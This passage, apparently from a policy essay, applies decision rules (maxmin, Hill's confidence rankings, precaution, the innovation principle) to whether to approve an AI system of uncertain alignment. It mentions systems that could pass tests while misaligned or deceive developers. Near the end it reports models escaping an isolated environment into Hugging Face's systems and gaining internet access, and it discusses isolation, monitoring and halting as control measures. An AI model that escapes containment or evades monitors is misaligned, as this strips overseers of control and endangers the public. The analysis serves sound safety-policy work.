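| Rule | 0.01% to 10% | 0.01% to 0.15% | 0.01% to 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Minimax regret | refuse | approve | approve |
| Hurwicz | approve if the worst end has less than 0.9% of the weight | approve if it has less than 64% | approve |
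| E-admissibility | either | either | approve |

With two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the arithmetic midpoint of the range as a best guess, and the Hurwicz rule gives the same answer as using some other point in the range. Using either rule therefore requires justifying that point. Maxmin does not require choosing a point inside the range, but its answer depends entirely on where the range ends.

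*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates the evidence from the decision rule. It calls a choice objectively rational if it is better under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value across the set is higher than the alternative's. In the running example, neither approval nor refusal is objectively rational, because some probabilities favor approval and others favor refusal, but refusal is subjectively rational. A regulator that refuses on these grounds should not say that the evidence requires refusal, since the decision also depends on the regulator's attitude to uncertainty.

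Few organisations manage risk this way. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reviewed 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still dominate. They left imprecise probability out of their main classification because it only partly fits their focus on methods in common operational use.

### Who has to prove what

Policymakers more often express this view as a precautionary principle than as a decision rule. The principle has more than twenty definitions, and Kaivanto distinguishes weak, strong and super-strong versions. These versions differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof and how much proof that party must provide.

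| Version | Source | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | not stated | not stated, but a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | disagreement about p does not excuse doing nothing |
| Strong | Wingspread Statement, 1998 | on whoever proposes the activity | not stated | the developer must show that the system is aligned, but the approver still has to decide how convincingly |
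| Super-strong | Blackwelder, 2002 | on whoever wants to proceed | evidence that the damage will not occur | the upper probability must be zero |

Sunstein (2002) criticizes precaution in *The Paralyzing Principle* but considers the weak version sensible. The weak version doesn't settle the running example, because it only rules out one argument for inaction. The super-strong version gives the same answer in every example. Kaivanto notes that, read literally, it requires 100% proof, which is more than any court demands. No imperfect test can provide such proof, because if a misaligned system has any chance of passing, a pass leaves some probability of misalignment. An approver who followed this version could never approve anything that might be catastrophic, whether or not it was an AI system and however good its tests were.

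A rule that Peterson proposed in 2003 has a similar effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. If a loss of 1,000 is beyond the limit, the rule excludes approval even when the probability of that loss is one in a trillion.

Using the upper probability is best understood as the strong version with a number added. The developer bears the burden of proof and must show that alignment is at least 99.9% probable on every probability assignment the evidence leaves open. That is stricter than any standard Kaivanto lists for judges in continental European civil cases, the highest of which is 99.8%. But it does not require certainty, and according to the encyclopedia, it is a misconception that reversing the burden of proof does.

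AI proposals fall on both sides of this line. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some researchers want developers to submit safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) showing that the probability of catastrophe during deployment is below an acceptable threshold. This is the strong version with a finite standard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty under which states would stop activities that bring superintelligence materially closer. The treaty's stated ground for the ban is uncertainty about when further progress would produce superintelligence. That goes well beyond the Rio Declaration, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The paper lists human extinction as the consequence of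 wrongly continuing. The consequences of wrongly halting are the loss of economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and the risk of falling behind countries that don't take part.

Some philosophers doubt that precautionary principles are coherent. Peterson showed that certain precise versions conflict with other criteria for good decisions, and defenders replied that his results don't apply under deep uncertainty. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends the results to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot compare. Maxmin is less open to this objection than a loosely worded principle, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that its axioms are consistent with one another. However, Hill argues that one of those axioms, certainty-independence, is not reasonable.

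### Hill's rule: higher stakes require more confidence

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views well, and allows the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer willing to rely on the estimate.

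Neither a best guess nor the ordinary maxmin rule can justify this, because multiplying the benefit and the loss by the same number does not change the threshold. Hill illustrates the problem with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red, and a small bet has a thousandth of those stakes. If the governor uses only what is certain, the large bet has a worst expected value of −$100,000. If the governor trusts the advisers, the small bet has an expected value of at least $9,989.90. It seems reasonable to refuse the large bet and take the small one, but someone who applies maxmin to a fixed set of probabilities and refuses the large bet must also refuse the small one.

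Hill proposes replacing the single credal set with a confidence ranking, a series of sets that each contain the one before. The larger the set, the vaguer the claims it supports, but the more confidence the decision-maker has in them. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, with larger sets for higher stakes. In the version Hill studies in most detail, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible consequence, and the decision-maker applies maxmin to the assigned set.

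Suppose evaluators are moderately confident that p is at most 2% and more confident that it is at most 5%. If the loss could reach 1,000, they will rely only on the 10% limit, but for a loss of 1 or less they will accept an optimistic estimate of at most 0.08%.

| Benefit | Loss | Approval threshold | Upper probability at these stakes | Hill's rule | Maxmin with a fixed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
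| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.08% | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 2% | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99% | 5% | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | refuse | refuse |

The first row could be a small pilot of the system in the last row, with a thousandth of the benefit and of the loss. The threshold is the same for both, but an approver who follows Hill's rule can allow the pilot and refuse the full release.

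This is the closest formal counterpart to inductive risk. In the simple formula, a larger loss increases the evidence required only by lowering the threshold. Under Hill's rule, a larger loss also stops the approver from relying on weakly supported estimates. If the upper probability stayed at 2%, approving with a loss of 1,000 would require test results about 20 times as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. With the wider set, the required ratio is 111.

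Hill also shows that people who follow the rule will not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. They do give up the principle that the price someone will pay for a bet should be proportional to the stakes. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones. A person might pay well over 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 on black, but no more than $100,000 for one that wins $1 million. That does not seem irrational.

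A confidence ranking is also practical because it lets evaluators report several ranges instead of one, with their confidence in each, and the approver can choose among them according to the stakes. The IPCC already writes some of its findings in a similar form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes its assessment that doubling carbon dioxide would likely warm the climate by between 2.5°C and 4°C eventually (high confidence) and would very likely warm it by less than 5°C (medium confidence). A government whose decision called for high confidence could rely only on the first statement.

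But the theory does not specify the cautiousness coefficient. Hill's illustration uses statistical confidence intervals for the failure of a reactor component, which run from 0.02% to 0.05% at the 95% level and from 0.005% to 0.065% at the 99% level. Engineers can calculate those intervals from data, but evaluators have no comparable sample of advanced AI systems, so they would have to rank their estimates by judgment. If they also thought that the highest stakes require a set containing every probability up to 100%, belief inertia would keep the upper probability at 100% whatever the tests showed.

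### The argument for an unreachable threshold

If the upper probability decides, it is possible that nobody can currently produce enough evidence for approval. The argument for this conclusion is:

1. The possible loss is so large that the approval threshold is very low.
2. On the evidence apart from the tests, the upper probability of misalignment is well above the threshold.
3. The approver may approve only if the upper probability is below the threshold.
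4. The available tests have likelihood ratios so close to 1 that even passing all of them would leave the upper probability above the threshold.
5. So no available test result would permit approval.

The argument is valid, and premise 4 has an exact meaning in the running example. To lower the probability from 10% to below 0.1%, the combined likelihood ratio of all the passes must be below 0.009. Weak tests alone don't make the premise true, because 45 passes would be enough if each had a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and the tests' errors were independent. The premise is true only if the tests share a blind spot or the system can pass all of them whether or not it is aligned.

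Premise 4 is therefore an empirical claim about tests and the systems that take them, and better tests could make it false next year. Premise 1 combines arithmetic with a value judgment about B and L. Premise 2 is partly empirical, since evidence can exclude some probabilities, but it also depends on which of the remaining ones the approver takes seriously. Under Hill's rule, premises 1 and 2 are connected, because a larger loss both lowers the threshold and raises the upper probability.

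Premise 3 is the decision rule, and no evidence about AI can establish it. An approver who uses the Hurwicz rule and puts 0.5% of the weight on the worst end would approve the untested system, with a weighted value of about +0.4. Levi's rule would also permit approval. An approver using either rule could accept premises 1, 2 and 4. But rejecting premise 3 doesn't always make the threshold reachable. An approver with a best guess of 1% can't reach it either if the tests have a likelihood ratio of 1. Using the upper probability makes this outcome more common, because a single probability in the set that stays above the threshold is enough to block approval.

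Defenders of precaution can accept this conclusion. They can argue that if no test can distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one, the developer hasn't met the burden of proof and should design better tests or reduce the possible loss. Reducing the loss may be easier. At an upper probability of 10%, the maxmin rule permits approval once the loss is less than nine times the benefit. A restricted release that kept half the benefit and held the loss to 4 would qualify, even if the developer learned nothing more about alignment.

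### Who decides what is plausible?

Since the upper probability decides, the most pessimistic person whom the evaluators take seriously has a lot of influence. Suppose everyone on a panel puts p at 10% or lower, and a new member says 50%. If each passed test divides the odds of misalignment by three, the system now needs seven passes instead of five. This gives opponents of approval a reason to add someone with a higher estimate, and supporters a reason to keep that person off the panel. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as an open problem how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk more consistent, so an approver can't yet turn to an agreed standard.

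The worst plausible probability may also come more from imagination than from evidence. Someone who can vividly describe how a system could deceive its developers may call 10% plausible without any observation that favours 10% over 0.1%. A person who thinks of more disasters will then arrive at a higher number without knowing any more about the system.

Defenders of precaution have tried to guard against this. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on one thing, that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds this into a set of conditions for using maxmin, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They answer an old objection to the rule. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maxmin selects the first, even if the second is 99% likely to pay 15. Gardiner would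 use maxmin only if:

- decision-makers have no knowledge of the probabilities, or only very insecure knowledge;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maxmin guarantees;
- the options that maxmin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

The running example meets the first condition by design, and a loss of 1,000 could well meet the third. The second condition is plausible for a slightly better chatbot, but much less so for a system that might produce new medicines. Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. But then the loss and the benefit have no common scale, so the loss can't be 1,000 times the benefit and the formula for the threshold no longer applies.

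The fourth condition rules out imaginary disasters, but it doesn't limit the probability an approver may assign to a realistic one. Experiments or a well-understood mechanism might show that misalignment is a realistic outcome, but they would not show that its probability could realistically be 10%. An approver can use Gardiner's conditions to decide whether to consider misalignment at all, but the maxmin verdict in the running example depends on whether the upper limit on that probability is 10% or 0.08%.

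*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea of one central precautionary principle. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigational systems match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices as weaker or stronger. If so, it is more useful to ask which precautions work for a particular system than how strong a precautionary principle should be.

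Daniel Steel (a different philosopher from the Steele who rebuilt Rudner's argument) offers the approver a principle with more parts to adjust. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he bases part of his case on the argument from inductive risk. His principle has three parts. The first is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. The second is a template: if a threat meets a given harm condition, and the evidence for it meets a given knowledge condition, decision-makers should take a given precaution. The third, proportionality, requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution, and that decision-makers choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

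Steel would have a regulator set a safety target, then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that it can apply consistently. A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Ethics, Policy & Environment* reports that his favoured version of the principle applies when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. For AI, someone would have to explain how training could produce a system with hidden aims and how those aims could cause a catastrophe, not merely state that something might go wrong. Proportionality would also count against refusing approval outright if a less burdensome restriction met the safety target.

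The Notre Dame review objects that Steel leaves terms such as "catastrophic" vague, although the harm condition depends on them. It also argues that his principle counts the same harm two or three times, because scientists apply it when they assess the evidence, regulators when they decide, and governments when they choose the regulators' rules. In the running example, suppose evaluators think 1% is the highest defensible figure but report 10% because the stakes are high. The approver then compares 10% with a threshold that is already low because of the same stakes. The extra caution raises the required factor from about 10 to 111, and the approver may not know that the 10% includes it.

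Hill's approach avoids hidden double-counting of the loss if the evaluators report their confidence ranking without considering the stakes and only the approver chooses the set. The loss still enters the decision twice, but everyone can see where. The approach doesn't determine how pessimistic the widest set should be.

Regulators in other fields have settled such questions by convention. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, toxicologists often take a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to get a reference dose for people. The factor is a precautionary default that regulators can replace when they have better information, and using it doesn't require believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. An AI regulator could similarly use an upper probability of 10% until a developer provides evidence against it. That would be more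 honest than presenting the figure as a finding. But toxicologists apply their factor to a measured dose, and an AI regulator would have no comparable measurement.

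## The view that refusing needs as much justification as approving

If the developer bears the burden of proof and no good test exists, the approver refuses. The formula counts refusal as zero, whatever happens next. But the refused system might have sped up medical research, and a less careful developer might release something worse in its place. Critics of precaution therefore want approvers to justify refusing by the same standard as approving. These critics include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, advocates of an "innovation principle", and computer scientists who distrust the available estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

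### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, takes strong precaution to mean that regulators must act against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects to this principle because it rules out every option, not because it is too cautious. Regulating creates plausible risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines, but it keeps good medicines from people who may die without them. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents will probably burn more coal.

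Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. Someone deciding whether to approve an AI system could easily make the same mistake, because people would know which system had caused a catastrophe but not which patients a refused system could have saved.

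Peterson's rule is paralysing because it excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an intolerable outcome. If refusing leaves even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the same catastrophe, the rule excludes refusal too. The maxmin rule avoids this by comparing the lowest expected value of each option. Suppose the probability of misalignment could be as high as 10%, and refusing could also leave a 10% chance of the same catastrophe. The lowest expected value is then −99.1 for approving and −100 for refusing, so maxmin narrowly favours approval. If refusing could leave at most a 9% chance, maxmin favours refusal.

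The formula already counts forgone benefits, such as the missing medicines, as part of B, but an approver may still underestimate them. If B were 10 instead of 1, the approval threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. But B would have to exceed 111 to justify approval at a 10% probability of misalignment, so knowing that refusal forgoes benefits does little to settle whether to approve without an estimate of their size.

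Sunstein's later work leaves more room for precaution. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Eliminating the worst case would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A society that paid to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious hazards it knew to be 90% likely. Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding it.

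Yet Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and gives AI as an example. Sunstein's earlier book *Laws of Fear* already treated the worst-case rule as particularly important for extremely bad outcomes, so this is not a complete change of mind. On this view, a possible catastrophe can justify refusal, but the approver has to count what is lost by refusing.

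### The innovation principle

Kaivanto traces the innovation principle to the European Regulation & Innovation Forum, an industry group that has promoted it since 2013. The group wanted European Union institutions to fully assess and address how their proposals would affect innovation. Under the weak form of the principle, regulators should count forgone benefits in full. For an approver, this means estimating B correctly. If the approver had left out half the benefit, including the missing half would double the threshold to about 0.2%.

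The strong form of this view makes approval the default. Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", argued in 2016 that governments should allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will seriously harm society, and that any problems can be dealt with later. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation in 2019, applied this to AI and argued that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto calls their version a mirror image of super-strong precaution, because it treats lost innovation as a harm that cannot be traded against other values. The R Street Institute (2023) is similarly sceptical of "so-called" existential risks, and stresses the work of professional and non-governmental bodies in setting norms for AI.

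In the running example, the strong form favours approval, since a range of 0.01% to 10% is not a compelling case that harm will occur. But approval has a positive expected value only if the probability is below 0.1%, and nobody has shown that either. The philosopher Huw Price saw well-qualified commentators on AI make this mistake, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) answers it with a version of Rudner's argument that a more disastrous failure has to be more improbable before we can safely ignore it. Someone who ignores a risk because it has no agreed number is treating ignorance as evidence of safety. Thierer's plan to fix problems later also works only if people are still able to fix the first serious problem after it happens.

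The strong form guards against refusals based on imagined disasters. Requiring a danger to be scientifically plausible also guards against them, while still allowing refusal over plausible dangers that no one has yet proved.

### Are estimates of AI risk too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to the probabilities themselves. They consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Car insurers can use records of similar drivers, and astronomers can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with a physical model to estimate how often large ones occur. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable precedent and no such model, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

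Those judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

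A good track record would not show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. Under the same rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so forecasters have a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks.

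The tournament's figures cover all AI until 2100, so an approver can't use them as the probability that one system is misaligned. But the criticism applies to that probability too.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty is also a reason for governments to want policies that help if the risk is high. That seems right, because an approver who rejects the 10% estimate for lack of evidence has to reject the 0.01% estimate too. Evidence that the estimates are biased upward would be a reason to lower the range, but nobody knows by how much. Dividing both ends by ten gives 0.001% to 1%, which still includes the threshold.

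In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. This is itself a judgment about probabilities, though it doesn't need a number. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also admit that it is uncertain whether each policy would help or harm, and by how much, and that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost through restrictions.

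Their better argument is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the regulator even if the estimates are equally bad in both directions. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that a powerful AI system is safe enough to release, and approval exposes those people to a loss of 1,000. The principle favours approval only if exposing people to such a risk needs less justification than restricting a developer.

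*AI as Normal Technology* also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The essay's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. A speculative risk can still be large, since a 2% chance of misalignment would be about twenty times the threshold in the running example. That research might show the true risk to be zero is a reason to do the research before approving the system.

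In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they ask for stronger justification when a government acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They write mainly about misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states, where a release ban burdens a company for what others might do. That objection is much weaker when the danger is misalignment, because the company's own product would cause the harm.

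They would rather invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. Resilience can help an approver who has no idea what the probability is, because it reduces the loss. If it halved the loss to 500, the threshold would double to about 0.2%.

### Adding the cost of refusal to the formula

Suppose that refusing leaves a probability c of the same catastrophe, for example because a less careful developer goes ahead. Refusing then has an expected value of −c × L instead of zero. Approving is better when

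(1 − p) × B − p × L > −c × L,

which gives a new threshold:

p < (B + cL) / (B + L).

In the running example, a c of 2% raises the threshold from 0.1% to 2.1%. An approver whose best guess is 1% should now approve, although nobody has learned anything new about whether the system is aligned.

The inequality can be rearranged as p − c < (1 − p) × B / L. For small p, the right-hand side is about 0.1%, so the original limit now applies to p − c, the risk that approval adds. If the evidence leaves both p and c anywhere between 0.01% and 10%, the difference could be almost 10 percentage points in either direction. An approver who can't defend a figure for p will have just as much trouble defending a c of 2%.

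The two probabilities are also linked, because whatever makes alignment hard for the applicant makes it hard for a competitor. c is the chance that refusal leads to a competing release that approval would have prevented, multiplied by the chance that the competing system is misaligned. If refusal has a 25% chance of leading to such a release, and the competitor's system is twice as likely to be misaligned as the applicant's, then c is half of p.

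If c is always a fraction k of p, the threshold becomes B / (B + (1 − k) × L). In the running example:

| c as a share of p | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9.1% |
| 100% | none; approve whatever p is |

So if c is half of p, the threshold rises only to about 0.2%. When p is 1%, approval is justified only if refusing would leave at least 90% of the risk in place, and when p is 10%, only if it would leave more than 99%. The 2.1% threshold looks generous because c is fixed at 2% while p varies. At that threshold, refusing would avoid only about a twentieth of the risk.

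Tests may affect one probability more than the other. Suppose p starts at 1% and c at 0.5%, and the system passes tests that divide its odds of misalignment by three. Then p falls to about 0.34%, which is still too high for approval under the original formula. If the tests are evidence only about this system, c stays at 0.5%, the threshold is 0.6%, and the approver should approve. If they suggest that alignment is easier for everyone, c falls to about 0.17%, the threshold is about 0.27%, and the approver should refuse. The case for letting a careful developer go ahead is therefore strongest when its tests show that its own system is safer than its competitors'.

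### When competition justifies approval

The formula assumes that approving an aligned system removes the danger from the competitor. If the competitor will release its system anyway, approval leaves the 2% risk unchanged, and the threshold goes back to about 0.1%. If approval would reduce the competitor's risk from 2% to 1%, the threshold is about 1.1%. Competition can justify approval only if the approved system would prevent the more dangerous release or protect people from it, perhaps by taking the competitor's customers or strengthening defences.

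The speed at which competitors catch up does not show that approving a system would make anyone safer, because they would presumably catch up after an approval too. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hostile states can match the most advanced AI systems within months, because the core techniques are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This suggests that others would soon have a system's capabilities even if it were refused.

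Where competition does raise the threshold, coordinated refusal may still be better than approving. With p at 1% and c at 2%, the expected value is about −9 for approving and −20 for refusing alone. If everyone refused and c fell to zero, it would be 0. Coordinated refusal is therefore better than approving whenever p is above 0.1%, and competition favours approval only when p is below 2.1% and coordination is unavailable. Even an imperfect agreement would be better than approving at a p of 1%, provided it brought c below about 0.9%.

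How hard this would be depends on who bears the loss. If two developers would each bear the full loss of 1,000, each would prefer to refuse as long as the other did, and they would mainly need a way to check on each other. But a developer that gained the whole benefit and bore only 5% of the loss would expect to gain about 0.5 by releasing its system, even if the other held back, so the agreement would need penalties. Each developer might also describe the other as less careful and use the other's plans to justify its own release.

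In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, while China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to coordinate a slowdown, according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. A shared measure could help developers check whether others were keeping to an agreement, but it wouldn't help much if an important competitor thought the agreement was a trick. An approver who cites competition should therefore say what approval would prevent and why coordination can't prevent it.

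### Can a delay be reversed?

Defenders of precaution can reply that a refusal, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. This is a good reason to treat mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals differently, but some effects of delay are also permanent. Approving a medicine later does not help patients who died waiting for it, and a catastrophe caused by a competitor during the delay would be just as permanent. Sunstein cites official guidance, in force in the United States until 2023, that let agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that agencies will often be unable to calculate those costs, because doing so requires the information they are waiting for.

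Even a small c can mean a large loss from waiting. In the earlier example with a best guess of 0.05%, an inexpensive test was worth having only if the loss from waiting for the result was less than about 0.3. A delay that left a 0.03% chance of the same catastrophe would reach that limit.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They warn that governments that wait to build this capacity until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. An approver who refuses has a similar reason to use the time to develop better tests or seek an agreement with competitors, since otherwise p may stay the same while c grows.

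If each year of refusal adds 0.1 percentage points to c, through competing releases that approval would have prevented, then each year adds an expected loss of 1, which equals the entire benefit of approving an aligned system. But with a best guess of 1% for the probability of misalignment, approving has an expected value of about −9, so the approver could wait about nine years before the expected loss from refusing matched the expected loss from approving now.

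## The view that approval should not rest on a probability of misalignment

An approver who relies on a best guess, an upper probability or the difference between two risks needs a figure for the probability of misalignment, or at least a limit on it. Some researchers, and many AI companies in practice, try to do without one. They ask instead how much harm the system could do if it were misaligned, whether it is capable of serious harm at all, or whether the people exposed to the remaining risk could reasonably accept it.

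### Limiting the possible loss

The simplest proposal is to approve a more limited use of the system. A developer can limit who uses it, for what and for how long, and which other systems it can reach. In the running example, cutting the loss from 1,000 to 9 while keeping the benefit at 1 raises the approval threshold from 0.1% to 10%, the top of the range. With a loss slightly below 9, an approver who uses a best guess and one who uses the upper probability would both approve, so they would not need to settle their disagreement.

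They would still need the 10%. If a credible expert said 50%, approval would require the loss to be smaller than the benefit. If the evidence left open every probability up to 100%, an approver who went by the upper probability would have to reject any restricted release that might do more harm than refusing. Limiting the loss makes the decision much less sensitive to p, but the decision still depends on it.

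Restrictions usually reduce the benefit too, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss. If a restriction leaves a tenth of the benefit, the loss has to fall below 0.9, which is less than a thousandth of its original size. A useful restriction therefore has to cut the loss far more than the benefit. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI offers some advanced capabilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted. Vetting is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it doesn't make a misaligned system any less misaligned. Limiting what the system can reach, such as the internet or a company's own servers, addresses misalignment more directly. A system that summarises documents might keep most of its value under such limits, while one that manages a company's software would lose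 nearly all of it.

The limits also have to hold. Suppose they keep the loss to 9 when they work, and the full loss of 1,000 occurs when they fail. If f is the probability that they fail when the system is misaligned, the expected loss from a misaligned system is

9 × (1 − f) + 1,000 × f.

| Probability that the limits fail (f) | Expected loss if misaligned | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 10% |
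| 0.1% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 19 | 5% |
| 10% | 108 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 505 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A failure rate of only 1% halves the threshold. If tighter limits kept the loss to 4, approval would still be justified at a p of 10%, but only if f were below about 0.5%.

For the most capable systems, f is clearly not zero. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated research environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On September 20, another research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work.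 It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's answer, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), is to use four safeguards at once: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. Suppose isolation and monitoring each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time, which is within the 0.5% limit. If whatever defeats one also defeats the other, both fail 5% of the time, and the threshold drops to about 1.8%. The September incident is mildly encouraging on this point, because monitoring caught what isolation had missed.

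OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it tests its isolation by having teams of its own models try to get out. This suggests a good defence of limited approval, which is that the chance of the barriers failing is easier to study than the chance of the system being misaligned. Testers can see whether an attempt to cross a barrier succeeds, but nobody can observe a system's aims directly. However, these tests show how well the barriers hold against OpenAI's existing models. They are weaker evidence about a more capable successor, which is the system an approver will have to consider next.

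### Trials and sandboxes

An approver can limit a system to a small trial at first, then allow wider use if the trial goes well. Governments apply this idea in regulatory sandboxes, where a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale.

Kaivanto explains sandboxes with the same signal detection model that produced the red, amber and green lights. A sandbox limits the loss from wrongly allowing the product, which keeps the regulator in the amber zone, where new evidence can still change the decision. In the running example, if p is 10% and the loss is 1,000, approval requires a test result that an aligned system is at least 111 times as likely to produce as a misaligned one. If a sandbox holds the loss to 9, the critical likelihood ratio is 1, so any result that favours alignment even slightly is enough for approval. The firm and the regulator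 can also use the trial to learn how large a loss each kind of error would cause and which changes to the product would reduce it.

Kaivanto thinks that sandboxes are poorly suited to general-purpose models, because a regulator cannot bound the harm from an error when the possible uses are open-ended. People can also run some of these models on their own computers in other countries, where a regulator would struggle to enforce a time limit. Kaivanto concludes that if sandboxes can work for such models, the justification will have to come from another theory.

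This is a strong objection to putting a whole model in a sandbox, but a weaker one to a trial of one application. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patient records on computers with no internet connection, the regulator can list most of what the system could affect. But each approval then covers very little, so the regulator has to issue a great many.

In principle, a series of trials could take a system all the way to full release. Suppose the probability of misalignment could be as high as 10%, the benefit stays at 1, and the possible loss rises from just under 9 to 100 and then to 1,000. The developer can begin without test results. Before the loss rises to 100, an aligned system must be about 11 times as likely as a misaligned one to get through the first trial without trouble. Before it rises to 1,000, an aligned system must also be 10 times as likely to get through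 the second. If aligned systems never cause trouble, each trial has to expose roughly 90% of the misaligned systems that enter it.

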